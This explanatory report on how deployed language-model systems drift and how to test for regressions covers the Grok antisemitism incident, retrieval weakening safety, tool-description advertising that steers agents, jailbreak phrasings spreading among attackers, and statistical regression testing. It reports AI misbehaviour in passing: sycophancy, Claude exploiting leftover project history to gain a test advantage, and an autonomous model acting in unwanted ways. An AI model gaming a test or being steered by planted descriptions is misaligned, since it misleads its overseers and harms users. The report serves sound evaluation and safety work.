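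The July incident involved two changes. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added an instruction to Grok's public prompt over the weekend of 4 July not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok unexpectedly brought back old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the code update was live for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the bot.

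xAI ran ablations and blamed three of the old lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces from a post by the Grok account. They told the bot to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok reinforced whatever hate speech a thread already contained. The fault thus depended on the users' posts as well as on the instructions, and a test made of polite posts would probably have missed it. xAI's explanation concentrates on the code update. From the timing alone, outsiders cannot tell how much the new line in the public prompt contributed.

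In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned that teams often leave old experimental code in a live program behind switches, and that testing every combination of switches becomes difficult or impossible. Their example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

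A week after the July incident, xAI described another problem with its new model, Grok 4. According to a company statement quoted by Willison, Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the earlier incident, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". New web pages had changed the answer to a question that would have been harmless a month before.

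### How retrieved documents change answers

Operators use retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, to give a model current or private information without retraining it. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, describe the standard process:

1. A search program, the retriever, compares the user's question q with every document in a collection and ranks the documents by relevance.
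2. It takes the top k documents, where k is a small number such as five.
3. The software joins an instruction i, the documents D and the question into one text.
4. The model G reads this text and writes the response, r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q), where ⊕ stands for joining the pieces with a template.

Editing a document can change the answers that rely on it, and adding a document can change answers by pushing another one out of the top k. Suppose that the refund assistant retrieves the two most relevant documents. For a question about returning a coat, these are the refund policy, with a relevance score of 0.82, and a list of exceptions, with a score of 0.74. The marketing team then uploads an announcement for last winter's sale that offers refunds within 60 days and scores 0.79. The assistant no longer receives the exceptions and may promise the customer 60 days, although nobody has changed the policy,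 the prompt or the model.

An and colleagues measured how retrieval affects safety. They asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier judged whether the answers were safe. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with retrieval. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it gave unsafe answers in all 16 risk categories, up from 7. Even one document could change a model's behaviour significantly.

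Harmful documents explain only a small part of this. The researchers used two models to screen the sets of retrieved paragraphs and found harmful answers in 5.3% of them. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of questions whose sets contained harmful answers and to 7.9% of questions with safe sets. Weighted by how common each kind of set was, these rates give an overall rate of about 9.2% (0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9%), and more than four fifths of that comes from the safe sets. In some cases the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a document about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

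The instruction may be part of the cause, because the set-ups with and without retrieval used different instructions. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources does not resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse. Their experiment does not separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the documents.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five small models in four conditions. They chose the documents themselves to find out what affects the models' answers. The table shows how often three of the models gave the correct, and therefore dangerous, answer.

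| Documents supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 10.4% | 15.9% |
| Random harmless documents | 0.3% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Documents on the topic, without the answer | 4.3% | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| Documents including one with the answer | 41.3% | 41.0% | 82.9% |

Random documents produced the safest results, so longer text alone did not make the models less safe. With related documents that lacked the answer, automatic judges found that three of the five models gave harmful responses at or below their original rates, but Qwen's rate rose considerably. This qualifies An and colleagues' finding that harmless documents are enough to make most models less safe, although the two studies used different models, questions and ways of choosing documents.

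According to both studies, a safety test run without retrieval is a poor guide to how safe a system is with retrieval. The judges rated Qwen the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when one document held the answer. The last two rows of the table are especially worrying for operators, because a single upload can move a system from one to the other.

### How tool changes affect agents

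A model chooses a tool based on its name, its description and a list of the inputs it accepts, without access to the code behind it. If the model calls the tool, the software adds the output to the text the model reads next. A release test can therefore go out of date when anyone changes the description, the other tools on offer, or what the tool returns. Outside companies publish many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, and can update them at any time. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) derives 11 kinds of change from a study of MCP tools, from adding or merging tools to rewording the description of one input.

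Descriptions strongly influence which tool a model picks. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools, but added a sentence to one tool's description claiming that it was the most effective function for the purpose and should be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool with the added sentence in 78.3% of cases and the other in 10.5%. Order also mattered. When the descriptions were identical, the first tool listed was used correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

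GPT-4.1 handled about as many requests correctly with the advertisement (78.9%) as with identical descriptions (81.0%), so a test suite that counts only successes would not show that most requests now go to a different supplier. When the tools differ in quality, an advertisement can also lead a model to choose the worse one. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), adding praise to the description of a tool whose numeric limit was too low for the task increased how often one model chose it from 16% to 51%. The same praise never led models to choose a tool that covered the wrong area.

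In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026), Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy used 300 dialogues to compare several ordinary changes to how software presented tools to Qwen3.5-9B. They did not change what the tools did.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outdated or promotional wording in the description | −1.3 points |
| Renamed or reordered inputs | −0.7 points |
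| One additional, similar tool | −4.7 points |
| All of these together | −5.0 points |

The first two effects are small enough to be noise. The third is larger, but every dialogue had originally come with a single tool, so the change meant the model now had to choose between tools. Adding a twenty-first tool to a list of twenty might hurt performance less. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on another benchmark under more aggressive changes.

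Software could detect most of the new failures in these dialogues without knowing the right answer. Of 22 failures in cases the model had handled correctly before the changes, 20 involved invalid or incomplete calls, such as those missing an input. When the software returned the exact errors to the model for one correction, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.3%, whereas retrying without them barely helped.

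Changed outputs are harder to notice. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes tools that return a table instead of structured data, tools that return nothing, and tools that keep their name and inputs but calculate a different result. If the refund tool starts returning amounts in cents instead of dollars, every call still succeeds, and the assistant may offer a customer 100 times the correct amount. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

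A tool's outputs can change even when its version does not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 real MCP tools over eleven weeks. Seven returned different responses although their version numbers had stayed the same. The tools' code may have stayed the same while the data or services it relied on changed, so operators have to compare outputs to detect such changes.

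An agent's own notes can also go out of date. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six successive versions of a tool catalogue, in which tools appeared, merged, split or disappeared while every task remained possible. The best agent completed only 42.3% of the tasks, mostly because it is hard to find and use the right tools in a large catalogue. Better evidence of outdated notes comes from comparing agents with and without stored procedures learned from earlier tasks. All four learning methods helped on the first version, but by the third, agents using one of them completed fewer tasks than agents with no stored procedures. In a separate comparison with one model, average success was 33.9% when the procedures were left alone and 36.8% when they were updated after each change.

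### Changes that pass separately and fail together

Sculley and colleagues named the "CACE principle: Changing Anything Changes Everything" to describe predictive models that learn how much weight to give each input. If one input changes, retraining may change how the model uses all the others. The principle also applies to a language model with fixed weights, because the effect of each line of text depends on the rest of the text.

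Two changes that are harmless on their own can cause an error together. In a hypothetical case, a team shortens its refund assistant's replies to 50 words. The refund tool, which used to return only "yes" or "no", also starts returning conditions, such as a fee for opened goods. The assistant then tells customers "yes" but leaves out the fee. Neither change would cause this error alone, because the old tool returned no conditions and longer replies had room for them.

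| Failure rate | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Short replies | 2.3% | 6.0% |

If the effects simply added up, the combined failure rate would be 2.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.5%. The interaction effect is the difference between this and the actual rate:

I = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither)

The interaction here is 6.0 − 2.3 − 2.2 + 2.0 = 3.5 percentage points. If a team accepts any change that worsens the rate by less than half a point, it would approve both changes after testing them separately. An estimate of the interaction is less precise than an estimate of a single rate because it combines the random errors of four rates. With a fresh sample of 1,000 prompts for each version, its standard error is about 1.1 points, which is small enough to detect this interaction but not one a third as large.

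Several incidents fit this pattern. Anthropic found that the word limits hurt Claude Code's performance "in combination with other prompt changes", although it does not identify those changes or give separate figures. The updates that made GPT-4o sycophantic had each looked beneficial alone. In An and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B was safe without documents and most of the documents were harmless, but the model gave unsafe answers when it was given them. Interactions can also hide a fault, as when the change to Claude Code's display hid the bug that deleted reasoning.

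Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Ten independent on/off changes produce 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations. A team can instead test the exact combination it intends to release and, if the result is worse, remove one change at a time. Ablations on a finished prompt are useful because they measure each line's effect in the presence of all the others, which may differ from the same line's effect in last month's prompt.

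Improvements can also cause failures. Sculley and colleagues describe models that have adapted to an error in an incoming signal and get worse when another team silently corrects it. Prompts can contain similar adaptations. If a refund tool returns amounts in cents and the system prompt includes an instruction to divide by 100, then when the tool's supplier switches to dollars, every refund will be one hundredth of the correct amount.

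"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes a common precaution for input data that may change, which is to use a frozen copy until the team has tested the new version. Freezing tools and documents in this way keeps the release test valid for longer, but the copy can become out of date. An assistant that uses a frozen refund policy may behave exactly as it did in testing and still give customers last month's rules.

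## Changes in who uses the system and what they ask

Even if an operator froze a system's model, prompt, tools and documents, the system's failure rate could change, because users would send different requests. The world could also change, so that an old request needs a new answer.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a request and y for what is true of it, such as the correct answer or whether a refund claim is honest. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be split in two ways:

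P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift according to which of these factors changes.

In a covariate shift, the mix of requests, P(x), changes, but the correct answer to each request stays the same. Suppose the shop with the refund assistant opens in Spain, and a third of its messages now arrive in Spanish. The operator can detect this shift from the messages alone, but still needs to have answers graded to learn whether the assistant handles Spanish badly.

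In a label shift, the share of each true category P(y) changes, while requests within a category look the same. Suppose the assistant flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, it flags 6.7% of all claims, and 27% of its flags are correct. If fraud rises to 10%, it flags 13.5%, and 67% of its flags are correct. The operator can see that flags have about doubled without checking any claim. If the operator assumes that the 90% and 5% rates still hold, they can calculate the new share of fraud: (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 10%. But flags would also double if fraud stayed at 2% and the assistant began to flag 12% of honest claims. Someone has to investigate a sample of claims to find out which change occurred.

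A concept shift changes P(y | x), the correct answer to the same request. If the shop's courier stops delivering on Saturdays, the question "Will my parcel come on Saturday?" is the same, but the answer is now no. The operator cannot detect this from message statistics and needs fresh correct answers, complaints or news of the courier's decision.

Rao and colleagues list missing reference data among the barriers to monitoring. They cite research that found true outcomes after deployment to be often late, costly or unavailable.

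### How use of ChatGPT and Claude has changed

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) is the most detailed public record of changing use. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations sampled from May 2024 to June 2025, and had a language model sort the messages by topic.

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
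| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over the same period, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew faster. The share changed mainly because existing users began to use ChatGPT differently, so the requests a system receives can change even when its customer base is stable.

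The sample of ChatGPT traffic leaves out business accounts, people who were not logged in, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of model training. The excluded users include minors, for whom some failures are especially serious.

Use of Claude has changed over months and over days. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared samples from November 2025 and February 2026. Personal use of the Claude website and app rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on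 an average day in May. A test suite drawn from one ordinary working week would underweight weekend personal use and questions about tax.

People also increasingly give Claude long tasks to carry out alone. In the chat products, the median conversation in which Claude helps write a blog post or article has 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. A test in one setting gives little information about the other, even when the topic is the same.

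### Which shifts do harm

Many shifts make no difference to quality. Divide the requests into groups, and let p_k be group k's share of the test, q_k its share of today's requests and f_k the failure rate in that group. If the failure rates within the groups stay the same, the shift changes the overall rate by

Σ (q_k − p_k) f_k

If every group has the same failure rate, the sum is zero however much the shares move. The size of the shift also limits how much the overall failure rate can change. In the ChatGPT figures, the topics that shrank lost about 19 percentage points in total. If failure rates on the best and worst topics differed by 5 points, that shift could change the overall failure rate by at most about 1 point (0.19 × 5). This limit does not apply if requests within a topic become harder.

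A shift in what users ask can also raise the average score. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for information or advice grew faster than requests to produce something, and scored higher both in user ratings and on an automatic measure of satisfaction.

An alarm triggered only by a change in the inputs is a reason to check the answers, since fault rates can vary within a single deployment, as the section on replaying conversations shows for OpenAI. It does not prove that the answers have become worse. The section on operational metrics covers the statistical tests behind such alarms.

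If only the groups' shares have changed, the operator can reweight its existing results without running new tests. The first section's figure of 2.6% for the old configuration on today's requests comes from this calculation. Reweighting would have been a reasonable first step for the changes on Claude's website and app in early 2026, because almost all the tasks Anthropic found in February had appeared in earlier samples. It cannot help with requests that the test never contained. Outside researchers who lack access to real traffic face a further difficulty because public collections of conversations lean towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

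### Long conversations and memory

Real messages, unlike most test prompts, often depend on earlier ones. Chatterji and colleagues give the invented example of a user who asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers, then writes only "10 more". To account for this, they showed their classifier up to ten earlier messages. Some products also carry information from one conversation to the next, and a test account with an empty memory can't reveal the problems this causes. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

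In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

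Long conversations would contain more failures than short ones even if replies did not get worse as a conversation went on. If every reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 50 replies has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. To show that replies get worse, a tester has to compare early replies with late ones.

In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Scores for models specialised in medicine fell below 4. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found similar declines in models from different developers when a simulated user kept pursuing a harmful goal.

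Both tests put models under pressure, so they do not show that length alone causes the decline, and the second paper explicitly rejects that interpretation. But its results count against the simplest alternative, that later requests are just more hostile, because safety sometimes fell even when the measured pressure did not increase and the simulated user's messages became safer.

For *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI built a set of difficult long conversations from real scenarios, selected because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its difficult tests do not represent average production traffic, so the remaining 5% is not an estimate of how often users receive an unsafe reply.

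OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports the second measurement, which followed an update in May 2026. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The same update addressed risks that emerge across several conversations. A separate model now writes short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later chats. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses in tests spanning several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. A test suite that scores each conversation separately cannot measure such risks, because a request may be dangerous only in light of an earlier conversation.

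Long autonomous tasks raise a similar problem. In 2026, OpenAI observed an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods behaving in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

### The Epic sepsis model

Unlike chatbot operators, who seldom learn whether an answer turned out well for the user, hospitals learn which patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers could therefore check a sepsis model against real outcomes. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

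*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of Epic's model with the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

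Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, while the researchers used a clinical definition. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a high score after the order is of little use. A change of patients alone therefore can't explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

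*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the original sepsis model silently at four US health systems, using the same clinical definition of sepsis at each. The model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the patients and from how each hospital treats and records them.

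Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. It did better than the original at all four health systems, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

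### How deployment changes the inputs

Alerts can also change the outcomes they are meant to predict. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the alert can then count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think a large effect is unlikely, because recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

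*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes such feedback. In its theory, the data come from a distribution D(θ) that depends on the deployed model's parameters, θ. In the notation used here, the mix of requests depends on the configuration c, so it is written Q(c). A team that tests a new configuration c′ on today's traffic estimates R(c′, Q(c)), but its users will experience R(c′, Q(c′)). The team can't sample Q(c′) until people have used the new version.

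Retraining on fresh data changes the model, which changes the data again. Suppose the shop's customers would claim $20 on average without prompting, but the assistant shows them a "typical claim" and they raise their claims by half of that figure. If it shows $20, the average claim becomes $30. The team updates the figure to $30, claims rise to $35, and further updates bring both towards $40. At $40 the displayed figure matches the average claim, which Perdomo and colleagues call a "performatively stable" point, but the shop pays twice as much as it would have if the assistant had shown no figure. If customers raised their claims by 1.2 times the displayed figure, both would keep rising with each update.

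The general theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges if ε < γ/β. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ how sharply the model's loss (its measure of error) curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.5. Large language models do not meet the theorem's assumptions about the loss, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

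Users adapt to what a system offers. Requests for images and other media on ChatGPT jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image tools, and stayed higher afterwards. OpenAI also observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, when such use was not a primary focus of its safety work.

Users may also learn to get better results. In Anthropic's March data, people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or about 3 points more likely when compared on the same kinds of task. Part of this gap may exist because people who got poor results left. If learning explains the rest, a test made of experienced users' prompts would overestimate how well the system serves newcomers. Rao and colleagues report that such feedback between people and AI systems is still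 under-researched.

Customers can also learn to work around a system. If the refund assistant pays small claims without a photograph, some will split a large claim into several small ones, and the release test will have contained few such claims. Attackers search for weaknesses. If one phrasing in a thousand gets past the assistant's safeguards, a random sample of phrasings gives a failure rate of 0.1%, but once somebody posts the successful phrasing online, it may account for most of the attempts. If the operator blocks it, attackers will look for another, and a test suite made of last month's attacks will show only that the old ones no longer work.

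## Re-running a test suite after a change

A regression is a loss of quality or safety that a change causes in something that worked before. To find regressions, a team runs the old and new versions of its system on the same test suite and compares the results. Small losses are easy to miss among random variation, and the suite and its grader can become unreliable as they age.

### The procedure

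1. Record the old and new configurations.
2. Choose the tests that suit the change.
3. Run both versions on the same tasks under the same conditions.
4. Compare the results task by task.
5. If the new version is worse, remove its changes one at a time to find the cause.
6. Release the new version or keep the old one.

If users already have the faulty version, the team should restore the old one before it looks for the cause.

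A useful record lists the model version, settings, system prompt, tool descriptions and documents, together with the versions of the test suite and the grader. It also keeps every output, because the team may need to grade it again. Some hosts return each answer with a fingerprint, a code that identifies the software behind it. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) reports checking this code on every call to the grader, and warns that without a fingerprint, a fixed model name cannot rule out a silent change at the host.

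Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change to an agent and every model upgrade. If running the whole suite each time costs too much, a team can use the faults described in the previous sections to decide where to look first.

| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| Model weights, through an upgrade, fine-tuning or compression | The whole suite, including safety tests, in every language the product supports |
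| Serving software or hardware | Tasks that travel the same route as users' requests, under realistic load |
| System prompt | A broad suite, including tasks that seem unrelated to the edit |
| A tool or its description | Tasks that need the tool, and tasks that need a different one |
| Retrieved documents | Questions that now retrieve different documents, and safety tests with retrieval |
| Users or their requests | New tasks that resemble the new requests |
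| Nothing that anyone noticed | A small fixed suite, on a schedule |

Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends testing agents' intermediate steps. In its example, the agent is asked about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes only if it searches the web. The test stays valid whatever the weather is. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the tester did not foresee. A sensible compromise is to require only the steps needed to trust the answer.

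Conditions must be the same for both versions. If a team runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Friday, a change the host makes in between can look like an effect of the update. Alternating between the versions avoids this. Each attempt also needs a clean environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the project history left by earlier attempts.

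### Scheduled runs

A team cannot respond to a change it does not know about, so it also needs tests that run every night or week. Anthropic suggests moving tasks that an agent now passes reliably into a regression suite that runs continuously.

Even a small suite of reliable tasks can reveal a serious fault. Suppose the refund assistant passes each of 100 tasks 99.5% of the time. It then fails about one task every two nights, and five or more failures in one night would occur by chance about once in 6,000 nights. Five failures therefore justify an investigation, which can start by repeating the run and comparing the recorded configuration with the previous night's. A single night's run would probably miss a fall in the pass rate from 99.5% to 98.5%. Combining results from many nights makes such a fall easier to detect, but frequent checks require safeguards against false alarms, which the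 section on operational metrics covers.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose the old version of a system passes 60% of tasks and the new one 57%. The number of tasks a team needs to detect this 3-point drop depends partly on the error rates it accepts. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and requires an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real, which is called 80% power.

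To keep false alarms at 5%, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of measurements to exceed that threshold, the true difference δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The standard error is √(v/n), where n is the number of tasks and v is the variance that each task contributes. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ² ≈ 7.85 × v/δ²

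If each version has its own separate tasks, their variances add up:

v = 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.485

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.485/0.03² ≈ 4,200 tasks per version

If both versions attempt the same tasks, the team can score each task by its change: +1 if only the old version passes, −1 if only the new version passes, and 0 if they agree. Suppose 10% of tasks change outcome. For a net drop of 3 points, 6.5% of tasks must change from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass. The average score is then 0.03 and the average squared score is 0.10, so:

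v = 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0991/0.03² ≈ 860 shared tasks

This paired comparison needs about a fifth as many tasks as an unpaired one because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. A task that both versions pass, or both fail, adds nothing to the measured difference. The *evalci* library calculates these sample sizes and can simulate results for tasks whose difficulty affects both versions.

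Suppose the team runs 860 tasks, and 56 change from pass to fail and 30 from fail to pass. If the versions were equally good, each of the 86 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time. If the team ignored the pairing and compared only the two pass rates, it would calculate a probability of about 20% and might dismiss the drop as noise.

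This coin-toss calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend for detecting losses in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 tasks, then ran it again in four setups that should in theory give identical answers, such as on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results changed, about equally in both directions, and the test detected no loss. An 8-bit key-value cache changed 9.0% of results and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, which the test did detect. An 8-bit copy of the model changed almost as many results, 8.7%, without lowering accuracy, so the number of changed results alone is a poor measure of harm.

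A team should read the tasks whose results changed, even if the average score rises. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five upgrades of small open models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, each new version failed between 10 and 17 tasks that its predecessor had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey. For the refund assistant, six new errors about refunds would matter more than six better answers about opening hours.

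### Random variation between runs

The saving from pairing depends on how many results change. According to Kübler and colleagues, about 10% typically change between a model and its compressed copy at temperature 0. Other comparisons produce more changes, often even when the versions don't really differ. When researchers ran the web-development agents in the first section twice, the outcome changed on 11.5% of tasks.

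Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb for many benchmarks: with one run per task, v, the variance of the per-task difference in results, is about p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At a 60% pass rate, v is about 0.24, so detecting a 3-point drop takes about 2,100 shared tasks. Pairing then halves the 4,200 tasks needed without it, rather than cutting them by four fifths. If the two versions' results on each task were unrelated, pairing would save nothing.

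Running each task several times reduces this variation. Miller separates v into its sources:

v = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task, σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each version's scores vary between runs of the same task, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task. If ω² is 0.06 and σ_A² and σ_B² are each 0.09, then with one run per task v is 0.24 and the team needs 2,100 tasks. With four runs per task, v falls to 0.105 and the team needs only 920.

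Those 920 tasks require about 3,700 runs of each version, compared with 2,100 in the first design. Adding new tasks is therefore more efficient than repeating runs, if the team can get new tasks easily. Repeats are useful when tasks are scarce. In one of Miller's examples, a suite of 198 questions can detect a 13.2-point difference with one run per question and a 7.5-point difference with ten.

Wang finds that variation between runs usually exceeds variation from the choice of questions, at least in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduce the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

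### Related tasks

Related tasks make a comparison less precise, just as they do a single pass rate, because one update can break all of them together. For comparisons, Miller's remedy is to group the related tasks and calculate the standard error from the group totals:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_c T_c²)

T_c is the sum, over the tasks in group c, of each task's change minus the average change. Losses that occur together within a group make T_c large, while unrelated losses partly cancel.

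For planning, a team can multiply the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between changes within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the 860 tasks become about 3,200. Repeated runs of one task are also correlated, so the team should average them and count the task once.

### Showing that a loss is tolerable

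A new version may be worse even if a test finds no significant drop in its score. If ten results improve and ten get worse on a suite of 200 tasks, the score stays the same, but true performance could still have dropped by 3 points. Releasing every update that shows no significant drop also gives teams an incentive to use small suites, because these rarely detect one.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before running the tests, the team sets a margin Δ, the largest drop it would tolerate. It then assumes that the true drop is at least Δ and releases the update only if the results contradict this assumption. At the 5% level, the condition is:

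measured drop + 1.645 × SE < Δ

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this approach when a new model has another advantage, such as lower cost. The margin should be based on knowledge of the application, because a calculation can't determine how much harm is acceptable. A two-point margin may be tolerable for the tone of a greeting but far too wide for dangerous medical advice.

The table applies a 2-point margin to four results. In the first three, 10% of tasks change outcome. The fourth is Kübler and colleagues' result for the 8-bit cache. A negative drop is an improvement.

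| Shared tasks | Measured drop | 90% interval for the true drop | Evidence of a real drop | Evidence that the drop is below 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −3.7 to 3.7 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 0 | −1.2 to 1.2 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 to 4.2 | Yes | No |
| 25,282 | 0.79 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Yes | Yes |

The last result shows that a loss can be real but tolerable. If two versions are equally good and 10% of results differ between them, a team needs about 1,500 tasks run on both versions for an 80% chance of showing that any drop is below 2 percentage points (6.18 × 0.10/0.02²).

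If a team allows each update to lose 1 point, ten updates may lose 10, so the team should also compare each new version with a fixed older one. *TAME* (2026) reports a related problem with repeated edits to a prompt. In an experiment that started from a strong prompt with few real improvements left to find, the average score at some point fell more than 2 points below an earlier level in 7 of 10 runs. When the rule for accepting edits included a safety margin, this happened in none of the 10 runs.

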